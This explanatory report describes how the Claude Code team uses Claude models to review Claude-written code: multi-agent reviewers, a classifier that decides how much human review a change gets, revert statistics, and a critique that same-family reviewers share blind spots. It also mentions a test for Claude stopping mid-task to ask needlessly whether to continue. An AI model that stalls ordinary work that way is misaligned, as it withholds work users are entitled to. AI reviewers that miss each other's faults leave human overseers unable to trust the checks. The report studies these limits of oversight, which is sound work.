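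By July 2026, a named engineer had to approve every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and the team was turning common complaints into tests. One test checks whether Claude stops after two of five steps to ask if it should continue. After an incident, engineers added the faulty change to the examples they use to test their automated reviewer. But when Willison asked whether the team could be certain that a new prompt was better, Wu replied, "We don't have complete confidence".

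By October, Claude was writing about 90% of Claude Code, so the code under review was both a model's output and part of a product's harness. A reviewer can judge how well Claude programs by reading the code, but has to run the product to learn how well it serves its users. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) reports that the team aims to minimize human review time without increasing incidents or reverts (changes that engineers have to undo). Several agents look for bugs in each change, others vote on the findings, and a classifier determines how much human review the change needs. One change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and the team says nobody has a complete mental model of the code, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026).

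*Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) reports that between June and September, the number of changes added to Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that engineers had to undo fell by more than 40%. The number of faulty changes may not have fallen, however. If the number of changes exactly doubled and the share undone fell by exactly 40%, engineers undid 20% more changes than before. The share also includes only faults that somebody noticed. The lower effort setting stayed in place for 34 days and the caching bug for 15, and neither would have counted as a revert during that time.

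The blogger paddo objects that every automated reviewer in this process is a Claude model, and reviewers that share a blind spot will all miss the same bug. In paddo's projects, a model from another family reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them. These are one programmer's records, and paddo may have requested a second opinion mainly on risky changes, so the proportion could be much lower for ordinary ones. A company could measure the proportion by sending a random sample of approved changes to a non-Claude model and having people check what it finds.
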